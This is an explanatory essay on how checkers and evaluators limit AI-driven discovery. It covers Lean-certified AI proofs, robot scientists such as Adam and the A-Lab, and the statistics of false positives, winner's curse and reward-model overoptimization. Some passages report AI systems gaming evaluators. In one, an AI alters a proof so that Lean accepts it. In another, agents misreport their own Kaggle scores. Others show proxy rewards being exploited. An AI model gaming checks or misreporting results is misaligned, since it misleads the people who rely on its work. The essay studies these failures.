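Misstated theorems become a bigger problem when nobody reads the statements before counting the results. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, 1,939 of them already in Lean, and invites people to use AI agents to solve them. A proof checker "decides whether [a result] counts". Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that press coverage repeated the figure of 2,616 solved problems, although many of the accepted proofs had already been found to answer the wrong question.

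Sometimes there is no single right statement to translate. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. This requires judging what Erdős would have found interesting, which a proof checker can't do.

A Lean proof may also differ from the prose proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument to make Lean accept it. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is still true, but the changed Lean proof gives no assurance about the prose proof,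 which most mathematicians will read instead.

### From the Robbins problem to AlphaProof

Computers were proving open conjectures decades before language models. In 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a 1930s conjecture that three equations due to Herbert Robbins are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP derived one equation from another for about eight days until it found the proof, and the run did not make it any better at solving later problems.

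Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean accepted. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into a much larger number of Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Training on the accepted attempts made similar steps more likely in later ones, so AlphaProof could then solve problems that had been slightly too hard. Poor translations did little harm, since a mis-stated problem was still precise enough for AlphaProof to practise on.

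For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the target, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. A single open conjecture doesn't provide many examples to train on, but the variants did, so the system could make progress by solving a growing share of them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

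FunSearch needed a graded score because its language model wasn't trained during the search. Once a system could train against the checker, pass-or-fail feedback on many problems was enough.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the *zeta function*, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, has real part ½. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

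The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification follows four questions that Xena had set out nine days earlier:

1. *Is the formal statement right?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
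3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The claim occupies just two of the files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. This made the case unusually favourable, because people had little to read before they could trust an enormous proof.

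Compiling a very large proof can still take powerful hardware. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling such a proof is slower than checking a cap set, but much faster than refereeing a long paper.

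### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts, with solutions or partial results for 372 open problems. Only about 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena. Of the 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By mid-November, people had not put much of the release through all four tests, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

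OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

Other papers in the release also depend on one another. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that a proof about which equations a computer can solve in fractions uses two new results from the same batch. A complete Lean proof removes the risk of relying on an unchecked result, since the kernel checks everything the theorem depends on. Leech and colleagues also count 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

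Correctness is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that too many unread proofs will overwhelm the limited attention this process depends on. Their argument casts little doubt on the Riemann hypothesis, which many separate checks support. It is stronger as a point about usefulness, because no proof checker's kernel measures whether a proof contains an idea worth knowing.

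Aaronson is much more enthusiastic about the release, but agrees that understanding matters. If mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could use them to do "all sorts of new things", some of practical value. The alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models.

### Where did the evaluator act?

In some of the 2026 work, Lean guided the search. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 353 open Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Their best agent solved nine of the Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of the conjectures. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it could solve the same nine Erdős problems, but at greater cost on the hardest ones.

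In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that none of the problems had seen progress on the main question for at least a decade. Each solution came with a machine-checkable certificate, and the ten cost about $2,000 to produce, according to a Forbes report that Slashdot quoted.

The October release fits the thesis less well. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that most of the release's papers had no Lean code, and that OpenAI attributed almost all the results to a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing time on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. So the model could write good proofs in prose, often without producing a formal proof.

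The most likely explanation is that the model gained much of its ability from evaluators earlier, during training. AI companies train reasoning models on large collections of problems with checkable answers, and the skills the models learn carry over to problems without an answer key. Outsiders can't confirm how much this explains the October results. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of those results, so it is unclear how often the model tested its own steps.

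The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI posted results on 372. Whatever selected those 372, whether a person, another model or the model's own judgement, was acting as an evaluator, and the sign error shows that it was fallible.

The results in mathematics therefore support a weaker version of the thesis than FunSearch did. FunSearch needed a program that could score every candidate solution to the specific problem it was solving. A trained model may need reliable checking only on a large set of practice problems, if what it learns transfers to open problems.

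### Are the easiest results to check the most common?

If AI's discoveries depend on how easy they are to check, counterexamples should be especially common among them. A single exception disproves a conjecture about all objects of some kind, and checking that exception often takes only a short calculation.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, shows how quickly a computer can check a counterexample. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to compute each point's new coordinates. For example, one map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial map, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*), reverses it. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches volume near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture said that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it.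 To refute the conjecture, someone has to give a polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place. A computer algebra program can check both properties almost immediately.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions. Fortune (2026) reports that the result came out on a Sunday afternoon and that others had verified it by the next morning. Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it.

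Most of the AI results are not counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release is similar, at 78 out of 372.

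These figures count against the idea that AI mainly solves the problems whose answers are easiest to verify. Within mathematics, where even a 17-million-line proof takes about a day to certify, how hard an answer is to check no longer seems to decide which problems AI solves. The figures don't show that checking is unimportant, because only false conjectures have counterexamples, which limits how common counterexamples can be, and Lean has made long proofs much easier to check than they used to be.

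## What changes when the evaluator is a laboratory experiment?

A computer can check even a very long proof within an hour, but a yeast culture takes days to grow, however fast the computer attached to it. AlphaEvolve excludes problems that need manual experiments, but robots can carry out some experiments without a person, and researchers have been connecting them to hypothesis-forming programs since the early 2000s. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call such a machine a *robot scientist*. It repeats four steps:

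1. A program forms hypotheses from a computer model of the subject.
2. It designs an experiment that could tell the hypotheses apart.
3. Robots run the experiment.
4. The program interprets the result, updates the model and starts again.

### Choosing which experiment to run

The first robot scientist studied how yeast makes three of its amino acids, which was already known. Yeast makes each one through a chain of chemical steps, and each step needs an enzyme built from the instructions in a gene. If researchers delete that gene, the chain breaks and the yeast stops growing. In a simple chain, feeding the yeast a substance from after the break restores growth, but feeding it one from before the break does not. So each hypothesis about what the deleted gene does predicts which nutrients will restore growth.

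An experiment is informative if the hypotheses disagree about its result. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, explain a common way to measure this. If |M| hypotheses remain and l_x of them predict outcome x, the information expected from experiment e is

H_e = −Σ_x (l_x / |M|) log₂(l_x / |M|).

Suppose eight equally likely hypotheses remain and the yeast will either grow or not. If four hypotheses predict growth and four don't, the experiment gives one bit of information and halves the list. A split of one against seven gives 0.54 bits on average. If all eight predict the same outcome, the experiment gives no information about which is right, so there is no reason to run it.

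The most informative experiment may be too expensive to run first. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists relative prices for the nutrients, which range from 10 for anthranilate to 9,375 for phosphoenolpyruvate, with shikimic acid at 633. If the even split needs shikimic acid and the one-against-seven split needs only anthranilate, it makes sense to run the anthranilate test first, because it adds less than 2% to the bill and has a one-in-eight chance of making the more expensive test unnecessary. The robot scientist's program made this kind of calculation for every available experiment. According to slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, it worked out what each hypothesis predicted, estimated the expected cost of experimentation, and ran the trial with the lowest estimate, continuing until only one hypothesis was left.

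*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot with 360 possible experiments, each pairing one of eight genes with one or two of nine nutrients. Running them all would have taken about 180 days. In simulations, five well-chosen rounds, or ten days, were enough to work out what most of the genes do. On the real robot, choosing experiments by expected cost was a third as expensive as always running the cheapest one and a hundredth as expensive as choosing at random. The price of phosphoenolpyruvate probably explains much of the hundredfold difference, since a fifth of the possible experiments use it.

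Choosing experiments well couldn't make up for missing materials. Three of the enzymes act in sequence between anthranilate and indole, and the laboratory had none of the intermediate compounds, so no available experiment could tell the three apart. For five of the eight genes, the robot could at best narrow the answer to between two and four enzymes.

### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Adam, a fully automated robot scientist built in 2005, worked on questions whose answers were not in its database. Biologists knew that certain reactions take place in yeast but not which genes encode the enzymes responsible. Such enzymes are called *orphan enzymes*. To find candidate genes, Adam's software looked up genes that encode the same enzymes in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. This produced 20 hypotheses, each naming a gene that might encode one of 13 orphan enzymes.

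The evaluator was a comparison of growth curves. Adam grew ordinary yeast and a strain without the candidate gene, each with and without a nutrient related to the missing enzyme. Plate readers measured each culture's cloudiness over time as a proxy for the number of cells. If the hypothesis is right, the nutrient should affect the growth of the two strains differently.

The expected differences were small. Biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss stops growth outright, and 14 of the 20 candidates have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the genome that may do some of the same work. According to Adam's *Supporting Online Material*, the robot therefore grew 24 copies of each of the four combinations, so each test of one gene with one nutrient filled a 96-well plate. It spread the copies over the plate in a balanced pattern because conditions vary across it. A machine-learning classifier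 then tested whether the two strains' responses could be told apart.

Adam's experiments supported 12 hypotheses for which there was no earlier evidence. Another six were already in the scientific literature, and Adam had treated them as open only because its database was incomplete. These six let the researchers check the method against known answers. For one of them, the growth evidence was weak even though the hypothesis was right, possibly because the gene has a near-duplicate that hid the effect of deleting it.

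The researchers also tested three hypotheses by hand, all about one enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. They purified the proteins that the three candidate genes encode and found that each could carry out the reaction. This is a much better acceptance test than a growth curve because it measures the enzyme's activity directly. One of the three genes was among the six with earlier evidence, so direct tests confirmed only two of the 12 new results. The other 10 depend on growth curves and sequence similarity.

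Adam's probable false positive shows how a precise measurement can still support a wrong conclusion. The hypothesis was that a gene called BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. All 11 nutrients that Adam tested had the predicted kind of effect, and the probability of such a clear difference arising by chance was below one in 10,000. But BCY1 was already known to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and losing a regulator could disturb growth in all of these ways. Sparkes and colleagues explain that Adam could not consider this explanation because its model of yeast did not include regulation. Repeating the experiment would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain, because growth is a proxy for what a gene does, and here its validity was poor.

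Eve, Adam's successor, looks for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, engineered yeast strains to depend on a parasite's version of an essential enzyme, and another strain to depend on the human version. A promising compound slows the parasite strains but not the human one. Eve can test more than 10,000 compounds a day. It tests a compound once and retests it if it looks like a hit, because single measurements give many false positives. A statistical model uses the results to predict which untested compounds are worth trying next. In a simulation based on a full screen of 14,400 compounds, testing between a third and a half of them was most economical, even after counting the cost of missed hits. One of Eve's hits was TNP-470, which researchers had studied as a cancer drug. Direct tests showed that it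 inhibits a malaria parasite's enzyme at about a thousandth of the concentration needed for the human enzyme.

### What did the A-Lab make?

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Berkeley, is the best-known case of a closed loop with a weak evaluator. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reports that in 17 days the lab made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. The targets came from a database of materials that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target, and robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product. If a recipe failed, a second program used the reactions seen so far to suggest different ingredients.

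The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to judge success. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that helps identify it. A neural network trained on simulated patterns estimated which materials were in the powder and in what proportions. The A-Lab then ran an automated *Rietveld refinement*, which calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculation fits the measurement as closely as possible. If the target appeared to make up more than half of the product, the system counted a success and stopped working on that target. A false positive therefore also ended the search for a recipe that worked.

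A good fit shows that a structure is consistent with the diffraction pattern, but other structures may fit just as well. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each reported compound and concluded that none was new. One supposed discovery contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, and its predicted structure had tin and antimony atoms in separate, ordered positions. Chemists already knew a compound with the same composition in which tin and antimony share positions at random. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and diffraction can hardly distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide.

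For 24 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab's builders classed as full successes, there was no evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a disordered version was already known. The fit to the diffraction data was very poor for 18 of the 36, sometimes missing strong peaks. For eight, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted, and three were already in the standard database. Some compounds had several of these faults, and only one had none.

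Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he gave further data in support of the syntheses and agreed a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The formal correction came more than two years later. In *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), the team explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They upheld 36 and found four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57.

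The critics were right about novelty. The dispute about what the A-Lab made is partly about the definition of success, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, in four of 40 cases the automated evaluator reached a conclusion the data didn't support, which is respectable. But it was close to useless as a test for new materials, because most of its errors came from the feature that was supposed to make the materials new.

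The difficulty is worse for inorganic solids than for molecular compounds. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist, told Chemistry World that changing the composition of a molecular compound usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, however, one element can replace another while the diffraction pattern stays almost the same.

### Controls inside the loop

A laboratory can catch some false positives by running more experiments before it accepts a result. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google prototype in which AI agents design molecules, plan experiments for a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise the next round. In a screen involving myoglobin, a muscle protein, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that the molecule did not really recognize the target. The system changed its design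 rules, and the next round went better.

Much of the Google team's work went into making sure that each experiment ran as planned. Their software tracks the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and checks for problems such as collisions or drawing up air before it sends an instruction. These safeguards matter because a bad result in a laboratory can come from either a bad candidate or a botched experiment. People still review the designs and supervise the robot. The report doesn't include the number of experiments or their cost, so it is better evidence that such a loop can correct itself than that it saves money.

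*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. The robot now works on brewer's yeast, and the system identifies biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results.

### How many candidates can a laboratory test?

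| System | Candidate | Time to evaluate one | Number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Program | At most about 20 minutes | About a million |
| AlphaEvolve | Program | Up to about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines | Thousands |
| Adam | Gene for an orphan enzyme | About four days per growth experiment | 20 |
| A-Lab | Recipe for a material | Four hours of heating, plus warming, cooling and an eight-minute scan | 353 |

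The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. At that rate, testing the million candidates of a typical FunSearch run would take more than 130 years. Some laboratory experiments are much faster, and Eve could test a million compounds in about 100 days. But Eve's speed comes from measuring each compound once, in yeast, which doesn't establish whether a drug cures malaria. Each of Eve's assays also took about a month of one person's work and $15,000 to build before it could test any compounds.

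Noise reduces the number further because measurements have to be repeated. A program that counts the points in a cap set gives the same answer every time, while Adam needed 24 copies of each culture. If the errors are independent, averaging 24 measurements cuts the random error to about a fifth, and halving it again would take 96. Eve avoids most of this repetition by measuring each compound once and retesting only the hits, with eight repeats at each of six concentrations, or 48 measurements per hit. AlphaEvolve similarly saves computing time by running its harder tests only on programs that pass the easier ones.

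More robots can run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as the yeast needs to grow. Adam could start up to a thousand experiments a day, but if each round must wait four days for the previous round's results, there is time for only about 90 rounds in a year. Evolutionary search is badly suited to so few rounds because it makes many small improvements one after another. Testing many well-chosen candidates in parallel works better.

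When experiments are slow, choosing them well depends more on what people already know. FunSearch could start from a trivial program because bad candidates took little time to test. The A-Lab's first recipes drew on more than 33,000 published synthesis procedures, and 30 of its 36 upheld successes came from those recipes, without help from the program that learned from failures. Even so, only 30% of the recipes it tried produced their target. The result depends more on the proposer when the evaluator is slower. This qualifies the thesis that progress follows good evaluators, because a field with slow experiments can still move quickly if its existing knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidates.

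Automation also affects which questions researchers ask. Chemistry World warns that closed-loop experiments favour chemistry that is easy to automate, likening this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is best there. In their final round of selection, the A-Lab's builders dropped 286 of 432 candidate materials because the robots handled powders in open air and calculations predicted that these materials would react with it.

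## How much can a search gain from a flawed evaluator?

How much a search can gain from a flawed evaluator depends on the kind of flaw. Adam could reduce the noise in its growth curves by growing more copies of each culture, but repeating its scans would never have let the A-Lab tell tin from antimony. False positives, noise and poor validity each limit the gain differently, and short calculations show by how much.

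### False positives set a ceiling

Suppose that a share *p* of a proposer's candidates are correct, and that the evaluator accepts a fraction *s* of the correct candidates and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Among the candidates it accepts, the share that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 1% of 1,000 candidates are correct, an evaluator that accepts 95% of correct candidates (*s*) and 5% of wrong ones (*f*) will accept, on average, 9.5 correct candidates and 49.5 wrong ones. Only about 16% of what it accepts is correct. Lowering *f* to 0.1% means it accepts about one wrong candidate, which raises that share to 91%. Raising *s* to 100% instead, with *f* still at 5%, increases the share only to about 17%.

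The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, so more sampling does not raise the share. It only makes it more likely that the evaluator accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the result for a search that picks one accepted candidate at random. After *N* samples, the chance that the search returns a correct answer is

C × (1 − (1 − A)^N),

where *C* is the share from the first formula and *A* is the fraction of all candidates that the evaluator accepts, 5.9% in the example with *f* at 5%. Ten samples give a 7% chance of returning a correct answer, 100 samples give 16%, and a million still give 16%. Meanwhile, the chance that at least one of the samples is correct rises from 10% to 63% and then to near certainty. The search has found the answer but can't recognize it.

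Iyengar shows how large this gap can be on MATH, a set of competition problems. Given thousands of attempts per problem, the small language model Llama-3-8B solved 98% of the problems at least once, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43% of them.

The ceiling matters most when there is no better test to apply afterwards. In the example, the flawed evaluator cuts 1,000 candidates to 59 and loses only one correct candidate in twenty. A slow but reliable test may be practical to run on 59 candidates but not on 1,000. Eve's retests of promising compounds work this way. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to guide a search but too weak to decide which candidates to accept.

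Checking each candidate twice can also raise the ceiling. Passing one check multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by *s*/*f*, which is 19 in the example and turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99. Passing a second check of the same quality would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 16% to 78%, but only if the two checks make independent mistakes.

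Language models that judge answers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority verdict from nine calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, which made *s*/*f* slightly worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 samples per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

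### Can a weak proposer make up for it with more attempts?

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model can match a strong one if it can keep trying a programming problem until its code passes the tests. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems with a few tests each. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, kept those that passed, and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests, which served as ground truth.

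Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and then fail the hidden ones. For example, one problem asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers. For many weaker models, programs that passed the ordinary tests were still correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

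More attempts can also make results worse. A model solves the easy problems within a few tries, so most later attempts go to hard problems, where *p* is lower and a larger share of the programs that pass are false positives. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, subtracted four for a false positive, and gave nothing when no program passed. Even assuming computing was free, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. That limit depends heavily on the penalty, and for some models the share of false positives grew much more slowly, which the researchers could not explain. The experiments cover only coding problems with tests written by people, but the ceiling applies to any search that relies on an evaluator with false positives.

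Stronger proposers create a different problem, because their wrong answers are more plausible. Iyengar found that the ordinary HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs can still be more likely to be correct, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. Suppose Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program. Then 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, and 97% of GPT-4o's.

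This advantage disappears on problems that are very hard for both models. If only 1% of each model's candidates were correct and the error rates stayed the same, the shares would be 40% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. Open research problems are more like this case. An error rate measured on one proposer's candidates may therefore be very inaccurate for a better proposer's candidates.

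### How much of the winner's lead is luck?

Noise matters when the evaluator gives a graded score and the search keeps the highest. Suppose researchers compare 100 recipes for training a model. The recipes' true quality has variance *t*², and each measurement adds independent noise with variance *v*². The recipe with the highest score is probably better than average, but it probably also had good luck. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution, then on average only the fraction

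t² / (t² + v²)

of the winner's lead over the average recipe is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof.

Say the recipes' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one percentage point and the noise has a standard deviation of two. The fraction is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The best of the 100 recipes will appear to lead the average by about 5.6 points, of which only 1.1 are real. Averaging several runs of each recipe divides the noise variance by the number of runs:

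| Runs per recipe | Noise variance | Winner's apparent lead (points) | Winner's real lead (points) | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 80% |

Averaging more runs per recipe makes the result look less impressive but helps the researchers choose a better recipe. It can also be a better use of computing than trying more recipes. With 1,600 runs, testing 100 recipes 16 times each would give a real lead of 2.2 points, compared with about 1.5 from testing 1,600 recipes once each.

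Held-out data gives an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is, but it does not make the winner better. It also exposes a recipe that scores well on every run only because it happens to suit the questions used in the search.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final test score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 test questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, had the same problem. When it started from an already good program and used 16 test questions, it reported average improvements of 25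 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The small test sets distorted the reported scores more consistently than they reduced the real gains. When a small model learned to classify questions by type, its real gain in accuracy was 13.7 points with 16 test questions and 24.2 points with 256. On school mathematics, the size of the test set made no clear difference to the real gain.

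None of the stricter rules for accepting a change that Hu and Tang tried improved on simply keeping the highest score over a whole run. Requiring a statistically significant improvement made the system reject many good changes and reduced the real gain on the question-classification task by 7 to 12 points. A final measurement of the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

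The problem can almost disappear when test sets are large. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), research agents improved models on eight machine-learning tasks, using test sets of at least 5,000 items. The agents reused each test set for up to several hundred iterations, yet the models' scores on it stayed close to their scores on held-out data. The agents did just as well when told only whether each new model beat the best so far.

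Bertran and colleagues attribute this to how little information a good strategy contains. They gave a new agent, which had no access to the test set, a description of the winning strategy that was at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The new agent matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set. Another possible reason is that the noise is small compared with the difference between a good strategy and a mediocre one. By the noise formula, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of only about 0.4 points on 5,000 questions.

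How scoring is organized can matter as much as the amount of test data. Agents competing on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, got worse results when they searched for longer, and researchers had blamed overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise instead. The agents had been choosing their own test data and reporting their own scores, so a poor solution could win through a lucky choice of data.

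When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the decline disappeared. The agents' average leaderboard position was 13 percentile points higher after 24 hours and 18 points higher after 72. Choosing the final solution on data the search had never used made little further difference, which is evidence against overfitting. But the new procedure also prevented misreported scores and bugs in the agents' own scoring code, so reduced noise may explain only part of the improvement.

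### When more selection makes the result worse

In the simple noise model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so choosing from more candidates never hurts. This can fail when the score is a proxy with poor validity. Gao and colleagues studied *reward models*, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model as ground truth and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. For each prompt, they generated *n* answers and chose the one a proxy scored highest.

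As *n* increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. The true gain followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here *d* measures how far selection shifts the answers away from what the model would normally write. The constant α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000, the largest number tested, reduces the gain to 0.66. Reinforcement learning against the proxy also made the true score rise and then fall, with a slightly different formula.

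Gao and colleagues explain the fall with the example of answer length. If longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Among ten answers, the longer ones may well be better, but among 60,000, the proxy may give its highest score to an answer much longer than any it was trained on, at a length where adding more no longer helps. The spiked curves that AlphaEvolve found are a similar case.

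More training data makes the proxy more reliable, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)}).

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *q* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. *K* is the amount of selection, which equals *d*² when choosing the best of *n* answers. Once *K* is larger than the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

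They then ran a larger version of the earlier experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as ground truth and proxies trained on *M* comparisons, where *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best true gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers grew roughly in line with the square root of ln *M*, which rises by only about 40% when *M* rises 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain. Growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fitted much worse.

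Both sets of experiments used a reward model as the ground truth. They therefore measure how a proxy departs from the reward model that supplied its labels, but not how those labels differ from what people want. In a field where experts' judgements are only a rough guide to the truth, that second difference would add more error.

### Does a stricter verifier lead to better discoveries?

The acceptance formula suggests that reducing false positives should improve what a search finds. Chen, Zhang and Zhang tested this directly in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (November 2026), fixing their hypothesis and main analysis in advance. One task was to find rules for scheduling factory orders. The other was to find rules for how much computing work vehicles should pass to roadside equipment, using recorded taxi routes in Beijing.

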